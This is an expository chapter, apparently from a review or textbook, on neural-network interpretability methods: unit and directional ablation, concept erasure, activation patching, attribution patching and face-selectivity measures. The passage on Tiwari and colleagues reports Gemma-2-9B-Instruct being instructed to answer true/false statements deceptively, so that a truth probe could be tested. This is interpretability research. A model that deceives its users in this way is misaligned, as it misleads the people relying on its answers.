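| Both | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Both units seem useless when removed one at a time, although together they carry all of the network's information about shape. If removing a unit doesn't lower performance, the network can do without that unit while the rest is intact, but the unit may still play a part in the answer.

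Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from their digit network and found that removing some pairs did more harm than the two separate ablations added together. With one pair removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it still recognised when either unit was removed alone. But a layer with 768 units has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

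A common alternative is *cumulative ablation*, which removes more and more units and tracks how accuracy falls. Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order and found that networks trained to memorise random labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on real ones. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation to study selectivity, and their results suggested that selective units were mildly beneficial after all. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos attributed the conflicting results to single-unit ablation. They instead penalised selectivity during training, which tests whether a network needs selective units at all rather than whether a trained network depends on the ones it has.

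Retraining after an ablation also changes what the experiment tests, from whether the trained network relied on the removed units to whether the task requires them. In VGG-19, an image network with 16 convolutional layers, Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the kernels in each of the two layers where damage did the most harm. After one further pass through the training data, the network could do the task without them, with accuracy within one percentage point of the original. With about 80% of a layer's kernels removed, it came within four points.

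### Controls for larger removals

Removing many parts at once prevents redundant parts from compensating for each other, but it can also damage a network in ways unrelated to the task. Researchers therefore compare the result with that of removing an equally large random set. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, added a comparison with other tasks. They studied *circuits*, small sets of components that supposedly carry out one task, in five language models and six tasks such as addition and multiple-choice science questions.

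In one study, researchers estimated which 10% of the attention heads and MLP blocks mattered most for each of 1,000 examples of a task. They defined the task's circuit as the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit did more harm than zeroing random components of the same number and type. But zeroing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much harm. The average difference between zeroing a task's own circuit and zeroing another task's was 0.7 percentage points with one way of estimating importance and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which probably matter for almost anything the model does.

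Circuits made of individual MLP units were much more specific to their task, but they covered only about 4% of the units that mattered for a typical example, so we can learn little from them about how the model handles the task in general. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Showing that a set of components is specialised requires tests on other tasks, because a random control can only show that the set is unusually important.

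### Removing a direction

A feature often lies along a direction that no single unit matches. If $w$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $h$ is the layer's activations, *directional ablation* computes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

The product $h \cdot w$ measures how far the activations extend along $w$. Subtracting that amount of $w$ from the activations removes their component in this direction without changing anything perpendicular to it.

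In the two-unit layer, shape lies along $w = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing this direction changes the activations for a red triangle from (4, 2) to (3, 3). Units A and B become equal for every picture, so the network always answers "square" and scores 50%, while colour remains perfectly readable. Removing the colour direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the same activations to (1, −1), and every answer stays correct. Directional ablation can therefore remove shape or colour separately, whereas zeroing unit A affects both.

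Researchers usually use a probe to choose the direction $w$ to ablate. If accuracy drops, they conclude that the network needs the feature, and if it doesn't, that the network can do without it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the feature usually remains in the layer after ablation. Suppose a layer holds two copies of a feature, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the remaining copy. The network's accuracy drops if later layers use the first copy and is unaffected if they use the second, though the feature is equally available in both cases.

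Jiang tested this on three tasks in which a network reads a sequence and keeps track of something at every step. In the parity task, it reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the network reports their current order. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network with 128 units per layer: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running memory as it reads), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU.

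After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's. For the transformer on the bracket task, the new probe could still recover the bracket count with 100% accuracy, although the network itself had lost about a third of its accuracy. Because the count was still readable, this loss does not show that the network needs the count, though it would usually be interpreted that way.

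Jiang also checked whether a direction matters simply because the layer's activity varies a lot along it. Removing random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, so the harm came from the particular direction, not the amount of variance removed.

### Erasing a feature more thoroughly

One remedy is *iterative nullspace projection*. The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes all of these directions from the network's activations as it runs and measures how its behaviour changes.

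Jiang applied this method with a limit of 100 directions, and deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives the share of their above-chance accuracy that the networks lost. For the bracket task, it shows the effect of deleting 32 directions, because deleting 100 random ones was already very harmful.

| Task | Networks | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
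| Parity | Mamba | 46% | 0% |
| Parity | Other four | 78–97% | 0–2% |
| Permutations | All five | 85–98% | 0–4% |
| Brackets | Transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2 | 56–83% | 1–4% |
| Brackets | LSTM, GRU | 57–73% | 14–28% |

Removing a single direction reduced performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that the networks hardly used these features. But an appendix lists much larger drops on parity from removing one direction, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

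Many of the erasures were also incomplete. On parity, a new probe could still read the answer from the LSTM with 86% accuracy after 100 deletions. In one Mamba run, a new probe was at chance after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. This is puzzling because the layer was the network's last, so very little computation follows it.

Jiang found similar results in two larger pretrained models. On parity, deleting 256 of 768 directions removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, while random deletions removed less than 3%. Results varied widely between runs, and accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across parity and brackets. On the bracket task, both models' probes performed best in the last layer, but removing the probe's direction reduced performance most when done four layers earlier.

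Repeated probing may also delete far more than necessary. For a feature with two values, a linear probe can't achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess if the layer's average activations are the same for both values. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probe's total, so the average loss for each value is at least the loss at the average total. If the averages are equal, that total is the same for both values, and a constant guess does just as well. Removing one direction is enough to make the averages equal:

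$$w = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for the two values. For the layer with two copies, this is the diagonal, and removing it erases both at once. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a later method, equalises the averages for features with any number of values while changing the activations as little as possible.

Jiang's criticism therefore applies to ablating the direction that a probe learns, but not to every ablation of a single direction. A probe may rely on the cleanest copy of a feature and give little weight to a noisier one that still helps to separate the averages. Whichever method the researcher uses, training a new probe after the ablation takes little compute and tests whether the feature can still be decoded.

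Linear erasure can leave a feature in a nonlinear form. Jiang cites a method by Ravfogel and colleagues that blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but not another. Erasure may also remove other features that correlate with the target, and removing random directions does not control for this.

### Breaking a truth probe into features

A probe's direction may combine several features, only some of which affect the network's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate these features in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A published probe for truth distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly in layer 20.

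Tiwari and colleagues described that layer with a sparse autoencoder that had 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction $d_i$ aligned with the probe's direction $w$, using $|w \cdot d_i|$, and once by how much a tiny change in each feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings had little in common. They shared only 22 of their top 200 features, although chance would give two or three.

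They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution from the activations:

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is. The "shared" set contained features near the top of both rankings. Another set came from an algorithm that looked for the features contributing most to the probe's reading, taking account of both alignment and activity.

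| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model always gave a valid answer, so the changes in its answers did not come from a general breakdown. Removing the most aligned features had half the effect of removing the shared ones, although it took away more than twice as much of the layer's activity. Removing larger sets of shared features changed up to 27% of answers in the main comparison.

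Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone don't identify the features a model uses. The table supports this for the ranking by alignment. But the paper's title overstates the result, because the probe was a good guide once activity was taken into account. The set of features with the largest effect on answers was chosen to explain the probe's reading, without any information about the model's answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, about as many as removing that set.

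In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The ablation made the model more inclined to say "False" but not more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one main task, one layer of one model and one autoencoder, which reproduced the layer's activations imperfectly. Where answers did not change, the model may still have used the same information about truth, carried by other directions.

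### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Deleting a layer from a transformer means letting the residual stream pass it unchanged. If $f$ and $g$ stand for what two successive layers add to an input $x$, the network normally computes

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big).$$

In a two-layer network with shortcuts, which add each layer's input to its output, removing the first layer leaves $x + g(x)$, so the second layer still receives the original input. A convolutional network without shortcuts computes $g(f(x))$, and deleting a layer gives the next one an input it was not trained on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which ResNets, which have shortcuts, kept working after layers were deleted, while networks without shortcuts did not. In the paper's own test on a transformer, only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any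 other barely worsened the predictions.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) extended the test to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and also swapped neighbouring layers. They compared the altered models' predictions with the original ones on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. But deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

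Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, the network computes $x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$, which equals the original result if neither layer's contribution depends on the other's. These layers therefore seem to work partly independently. Lad and colleagues suggest that shortcuts make networks more likely to spread a computation over many parallel paths, so that losing one path has little effect.

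A layer can have a special function even if removing it lowers average accuracy only slightly. Removing a layer that is essential for one token in a hundred would barely affect accuracy over a million tokens, just as removing a unit for one class barely affects accuracy over 1,000 classes. The severe effect of deleting the first layer may be partly an artefact, since every later layer then receives inputs unlike those in training. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the first layer as an extension of the token embedding rather than an ordinary layer.

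They also propose that language models work in four stages. The early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build up features of the text. Later layers turn those features into predictions of the next token, and the last ones remove features that would interfere with the prediction. Deletion supports this account mainly for the first and last layers, where it does the most harm. The boundaries between the stages are based on other evidence, such as how far back attention reaches and how early the final prediction can be read out. Lad and colleagues describe these boundaries as fuzzy.

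## Where information can be read and where it is used: activation patching across layers

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activity with the activity from a run on another input, whereas ablation removes it. Researchers then check whether the output shifts toward the one that the other input produced. They can repeat this at every layer and compare the results with probe accuracy at each layer. The layers where probes read a feature most accurately are often not the ones where patching changes the answer.

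### Copying activations from one run to another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher chooses a second prompt that differs only in that respect, such as "The Louvre is in". The first prompt is the *clean* input and the second the *corrupted* one. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. At layer $\ell$ and position $i$, the researcher overwrites the vector with the saved one,

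$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{corrupted}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(\text{clean}),$$

and lets the later layers continue from there. The whole procedure is then repeated for other layers and positions.

The usual measure of the effect is based on *logits*, the scores that a model gives to possible answers before softmax turns them into probabilities. Let $D$ be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The share of the clean answer that the patch recovers is

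$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

so 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it fully restored the preference for "Rome".

The difference between two logits is unaffected by anything that raises the scores of all cities equally. Probabilities are harder to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the corrupted run strongly favours "Paris", so a patch that merely damages the model may lower the "Paris" logit, and the change in the logit difference can then look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately helps to detect this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the method of corrupting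 the input could both change the conclusions.

The two-unit layer shows why the clean and corrupted inputs should differ in only one respect. With a red triangle as the clean input, a red square as the corrupted input and A − B as the output score, the triangle scores 2 and the square scores −2. Copying unit A from the triangle changes the square's activations from (2, 4) to (4, 4), so the score becomes 0 and the recovery is 0.5. If the clean input is a blue triangle instead, copying A gives (−2, 4) and a score of −6. This patch also came from a triangle, but it moved the score further from the triangle's because it changed the colour information in unit A and not in unit B.

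Patching also misses whatever the two inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate the parts of a model that distinguish the two politicians, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

*Denoising* copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. *Noising* copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace were necessary. Noising is a form of resample ablation in which the researcher deliberately chooses the input that supplies the corrupted activations.

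The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose the correct answer depends on two components, A and B, and a researcher patches only A.

| Patch | Answer requires both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into corrupted run | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Corrupted A into clean run | Breaks the answer | No effect |

In transformers, one attention head may need the output of an earlier one, while other heads act as backups that take over when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Noising the usual head would then show only about 30% of the effect it would have without backups.

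In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in the next layer responds to the combination. In a corrupted run on random words, restoring the unit's clean activation is enough to bring back "Prize", but restoring the head's output is not, because "Peace" is still missing. The unit's clean activation already reflects the information the head copied, so a successful denoising patch, like a successful probe, doesn't show which layer did the computation.

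### Estimating patches from gradients

Every patch needs its own run of the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion combinations of unit and position in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. *Attribution patching* estimates all these effects together. For a component with activation $n$ and an output score $\mathcal{L}$, the estimated effect of noising is

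$$\hat I = \big(n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in the activation. Multiplying it by the full difference in activation between the two runs assumes that this rate stays constant. The method needs one run on each input and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

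The assumption fails badly when an attention weight is *saturated* (close to 0 or 1). Suppose that a weight equals $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and a patch changes $x$ from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. But the slope at $x = 6$ is about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is 0.020, about 1/45 of the true drop. Kramár and colleagues solve this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them.

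They also found errors where a component's effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the negative effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.1, and the component may be left off the list of important components. To reduce this error, they average several estimates, each computed with the gradient blocked through a different layer. They recommend using the estimates to choose candidates and then checking those candidates with actual patching.

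The accuracy of attribution patching varies widely. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were on average about twice as large. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error ranged from 7% for one model on a number-comparison task to 69% for another on a fact-recall task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

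Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinear steps after the patched component. They therefore added the next term of the expansion,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. With this correction applied in five small steps, the error for GPT-2 on a task about names fell from 18% to 3%. On factual recall it hardly helped. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning sign. In one model, a threshold on this ratio flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the seriously wrong estimates, though only about a third of the flagged ones were seriously wrong.

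### A transformer that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a vision transformer, where each token has a known place in the picture. They trained ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, further to count between 1 and 10 black objects in artificial images. Each object was either a square that filled one patch of the image grid or a rectangle that filled three. They used 1,000 images and held out a quarter for testing. The network learned to count the objects correctly in every image.

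In the main example, the clean image contained a square and a rectangle, and the corrupted image contained only the square. The network answered 2 for the clean image and 1 for the corrupted one. Huang and Chang copied tokens between the two runs, one layer at a time and in both directions, and measured the difference between the logits for "2" and "1". They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

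| Tokens copied | Layers where the answer changed | Probe accuracy in those layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, or the empty patches in its place | Early | Low |
| Square, present in both images | Middle | Weak but rising |
| CLS token | Last | Above 90% |

The first row is expected, because copying the rectangle's tokens in an early layer amounts to adding a rectangle to the picture. The second row is more surprising, because the square looks the same in both images. Copying its middle-layer token from the two-object image still made the network answer 2 for an image with one object, and the reverse patch changed the answer from 2 to 1. So by the middle layers, the square's token contained some information about the rest of the picture, although the probe could not reliably recover the count from it.

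The pattern reversed in the last layers, where probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token also passed 90% by the middle layers, but copying that token had the expected effect only in the last layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens into the CLS token. A copied object token can therefore still influence the answer, while a copied CLS token keeps receiving information from the objects in the other image. This transfer is over by the last layers. They call the explanation preliminary, and they did not test it by blocking attention between the tokens.

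Part of the result follows from the network's design, because the classifier uses only the final state of the CLS token. Copying object tokens after the last layer therefore cannot change the answer, and copying the CLS token there must change it. The experiment was needed to show how early the object tokens stop affecting the answer.

Another, simpler explanation for the mismatch in the middle layers may be that the patch and the probe concern different features. A patch copies everything in a token, while the probe decoded only the total. When the clean image had three objects and the corrupted one only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. With four objects in the clean image, the answer again rose only to 2, and copying tokens from squares as well never raised it to 4. The tokens may carry something like "there are other objects" rather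 than a count. Huang and Chang interpret the same results as evidence that the count in these tokens is inaccurate.

The probes also had only about 750 training images to learn ten counts from. Probes trained on more images might detect a count that these missed. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they used only one trained network.

### A feature that the input never states

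A language model may have to infer facts about a person from how they write. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents its conversation partner's expertise. The model played both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. Each speaker was a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, and was instructed not to say which.

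Okamoto and Sarti recorded activations from every fourth layer of an 80-layer model just before it wrote a reply. A linear probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy, and was close to chance (25%) by layer 40. A classifier that used only surface features, such as sentence length and the share of questions, reached 32%.

They then chose pairs of conversations on the same topic in which one speaker's level stayed the same and the partner's changed. At a given layer, they subtracted the first conversation's activations from the second's and added the difference to the first conversation's run. They measured how far this moved the reading of a probe in the last layer towards the second conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 48 pairs, the shift was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Adding random vectors of the same length produced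 no comparable rise.

Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents expertise long before that representation affects later processing. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because adding the difference turns one conversation's vector into the other's and so transfers everything that distinguishes the two conversations at that point, not just expertise. Attention can bring in information from the original conversation over many layers after layer 8 but only a few after layer 60, so a vector copied at layer 60 may reach the end nearly intact whatever it contains. Random vectors do not rule this out. A better control would copy activations from a different conversation in which the partner has the same level of expertise. The study's same-level control used two identical conversations, so the difference was zero.

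The measure also comes from a probe rather than from the model's reply, and probes for expertise performed poorly in the later layers. Patches in those layers replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens. But the predicted probabilities barely changed overall, with a divergence of around $10^{-8}$, so the replaced tokens presumably had almost no chance of being chosen. Okamoto and Sarti describe the work as an initial demonstration with one model, and note that the probes may partly reflect the model's recognition of its own writing.

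### Perfect probes and local effects

A probe can also score equally well at every layer while an intervention has an effect at only a few. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found this in Chameleon-7B, a model that represents text and pictures as tokens from one vocabulary. They used directional ablation rather than patching, removing the direction between the average text token and the average image token while the model answered text-only questions.

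The navigation questions described a series of steps and asked whether they led back to the start. The logic questions asked whether a logical expression was true. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic questions by 5.6. Navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points when the direction was removed at layer 6 or 7, by at most 6 points at any layer before layer 5, and not at all at layer 20.

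A probe on the full activations distinguished navigation questions from logic questions with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it could do that from words such as "left" and "true", so the perfect score doesn't show where the model represents space. They therefore ran a second test, on navigation questions alone, of whether the probe could predict if the route ended ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 it was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer.

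The ablation result also needs some caution, because much of the drop in accuracy may come from a failure to give valid answers. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so a model that lost track of the route but still answered yes or no would score about 50%. Chameleon answered only 42% of the navigation questions correctly before the ablation and about 14% after it.

The opposite case comes from BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating pictures, both connected to the same language model. Zhang and colleagues computed a text–image direction for each pathway. A probe given only the activations' position along the understanding direction could tell navigation questions from logic questions with 70–74% accuracy in layers 25 to 27. But weakening that direction by 30% across layers 21 to 27 reduced accuracy on navigation no more than on logic. Halving the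 generation direction reduced accuracy on navigation by 16.8 points more than on logic.

This shows that the understanding direction has no special role in navigation, but the model may still use the pathway's information. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from the pathway, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial questions and by 32.3 on the others. The information may be mixed with something the model needs for both kinds of question.

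### Readable or not, used or not

The counting transformer provides a case of every combination of decodability and causal use.

| Can a probe read the count? | Patch changes the answer | Patch does not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | CLS token, last layers | Object tokens, last layers |
| Poorly | Object tokens, middle layers | CLS token, early layers |

Information is easiest to interpret when it is both readable and used. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) gives a clear example in networks that predict from a set of example data. The researchers ran such a network on two waves of different frequencies and copied its internal representation of one into its run on the other. After a single block, the copied representation carried its frequency to the output almost completely, with a causal effect of 0.999.

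Information can be readable but have no effect for several reasons. In a transformer, the residual stream may keep a feature after the last layer that uses it, as probably happens with the object tokens. Other tokens may also supply the same information, which would explain why copying the CLS token in the middle layers fails. BAGEL's understanding direction is another example of information that is readable but not used, if "used" means used for navigation in particular.

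Findings that activity matters but is hard to read depend most on the choice of probe. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues found a direction at layer 8 that separated navigation questions from logic questions with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Removing it from the first nine layers lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81% to 53%. But the probe had not sorted coloured-object questions, and a probe on the whole layer separated navigation from logic questions with 100% accuracy.

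When neither probing nor activation patching finds anything, the information may be in another token or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The CLS token starts out the same for every picture, so in early layers it holds little information about the picture.

### What a successful patch leaves open

A patch that changes the answer shows that the copied activity can affect the output, but not which feature in it had the effect. Researchers sometimes try to narrow this down by copying only one direction or a small subspace of the vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the network does not normally use.

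Suppose that unit D is 1 for triangles and −1 for squares, but no later layer uses it. Unit E is 0 for every picture, though later layers would answer "triangle" if it were positive. The activations (D, E) are therefore (1, 0) for a triangle and (−1, 0) for a square. If a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the triangle to the square, the square's activations become (0, 1). Unit E is now positive, so the network answers "triangle". The answer changes because the direction combines D, which the network does not use, with E, which is normally 0. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this direction to recognize shapes. Copying both units in full reveals the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged.

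The risk grows when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared directions found this way with patches of the whole state. An attention weight of 0.01 becomes large only if its attention score rises by about $\log(1/0.01) = 4.6$. A learned direction can produce such a rise even when copying the whole state does not. When the researchers held the attention weights fixed, patches of the whole state kept 90% of their effect. The extra effect of the learned directions came largely from changes in attention.

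Patching results are more convincing when other interventions support them. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that ablation destroys the behaviour that patching restores, that the result holds for new kinds of prompt, and that copying unrelated activations has no effect. For the counting transformer, a useful control would be to copy a middle-layer object token from a different image with the same number of objects. If the answer changed, something other than the count would have to be responsible.

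## Units that respond to one category in vision networks

Many networks trained on photographs contain units that respond strongly to one category, such as faces, and much less to anything else. Researchers remove these units to test whether the network uses them to recognise that category. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and found that selective units generally mattered no more than others. Later studies removed whole groups of units with the same preference and found much clearer effects. What these effects show about the units' function depends on how researchers measure the preference and which ability they test.

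### Measuring a preference for faces

The *face selectivity index* (FSI) has the same form as the measure that Morcos and colleagues used, called the *class selectivity index*, but fixes the category in advance:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{\mu_F - \mu_N}{\mu_F + \mu_N},$$

where $\mu_F$ is the unit's average activation for faces and $\mu_N$ its average for other pictures. If activations are never negative, a unit that responds only to faces scores 1. A unit that responds twice as strongly to faces as to other pictures scores 1/3.

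Suppose a unit averages 6 for faces, 5 for bodies, and 1 each for objects, scenes and words. Its average for everything except faces is 2, so its FSI is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5, which suggests a strong preference for faces. But when faces are compared with bodies alone, the index is only 1/11, or about 0.09. To exclude such units, researchers can compare faces with each other category separately and keep only the units that pass every comparison.

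The FSI also ignores how much a unit's activation varies from one picture to the next. The measure *d-prime* divides the difference between the averages by the typical spread,

$$d' = \frac{\mu_F - \mu_N}{\sqrt{(\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_N^2)/2}},$$

where $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_N$ are the standard deviations for faces and other pictures. A *t-test* asks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. With $n$ pictures of each kind, its statistic is

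$$t = \frac{\mu_F - \mu_N}{\sqrt{(\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_N^2)/n}} = d'\sqrt{n/2}.$$

So $t$ grows with the number of pictures even if the unit's preference stays the same. The table compares two invented units, each with a response to faces that is 2 higher than its response to other pictures.

| | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average for faces | 3 | 11 |
| Average for other pictures | 1 | 9 |
| Standard deviation for both | 4 | 2 |
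| FSI | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| d-prime | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $t$ with 288 pictures of each kind | 6 | 12 |

*Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) counted a unit as face-selective if its FSI was above 0.3 or its d-prime above 0.65. By these rules, P is face-selective only on the FSI and Q only on d-prime, but both would pass a t-test. With so many pictures, even a d-prime of 0.2 gives a $t$ of 2.4, enough to pass the usual 5% threshold for a single test.

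### Networks trained on faces, objects or both

A more direct way to find the kernels that matter for faces is to lesion each one and measure how much accuracy drops. If removing a kernel lowers accuracy by five percentage points for faces and half a point for objects, the kernel ranks high for faces, whatever its FSI.

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) used networks to investigate why the brain might process faces separately from objects. They hypothesised that separation is simply a good way to recognise both. Recognising a face here means identifying the person, not just detecting a face. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other, so neither task provided all the features that the other needed.

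Dobs and colleagues also trained networks on both face and object recognition. These networks developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design assigned particular kernels to faces. In one of them, a VGG-16 convolutional network, lesioning a distinct set of kernels selectively impaired face recognition. The researchers found the same tendency, to varying degrees, for other categories such as food and cars.

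However, the training tasks had already separated faces from objects. The experiment shows that a network may divide itself when it has to learn two demanding tasks, but it does not show that this would happen without a task devoted to faces.

The kind of face task a network learns also affects how it responds to face-like objects. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) tested five VGG-16 networks on pictures of objects in which people tend to see faces, an illusion known as pareidolia. One network was trained both to identify people and to categorise objects. Two were trained on only one of these tasks. The other two were trained on one task in full, but with a single label, "face" or "object", for all pictures from the other task. Only the network trained fully on both tasks relied on face-like features, such as eyes, when it classified the objects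 as faces.

This difference barely affected how well the networks matched the brain. Gupta and Dobs used representational similarity analysis to compare each network with magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people who saw the same 96 pictures. The highest correlation was 0.13 for the network trained fully on both tasks and 0.14 for the one trained only on object categories. It was 0.07 or 0.08 for the two networks that had not learned object categories. Similarity over a whole set of pictures can therefore miss a difference in the features that networks use to detect a face.

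### Do selective kernels matter most?

Lado and Dobs used the VGG-16 network trained on both tasks to check four selectivity measures against lesions: the FSI, d-prime, the t-test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which resembles a t-test but uses only the order of the activations. They applied each measure to single units, counting each position in a kernel's map as a separate unit, and to whole kernels.

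The measures gave different estimates of how common face selectivity is. Up to 20% of units were face-selective by the FSI, but at most 3% were by the other three measures. For whole kernels, d-prime gave the highest proportion, up to 35%. Averaging a kernel's map produced fewer selective kernels than taking its maximum. Only the FSI showed a clear increase in face selectivity in deeper layers. The percentage of a layer that is face-selective therefore means little unless the measure and its threshold are also given.

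None of the measures agreed well with the lesions. In the last convolutional layer, the FSI came closest to the lesion ranking, but the correlation was weak, at −0.29. The sign is presumably negative because the most important kernel has rank 1, while the most selective kernel has the highest score. The other three measures ranked kernels much like one another, but differently from both the FSI and the lesions. Their formulas may explain this, since d-prime and $t$ both take the spread of activations into account, while the FSI compares the difference in activation with the unit's overall level of activity.

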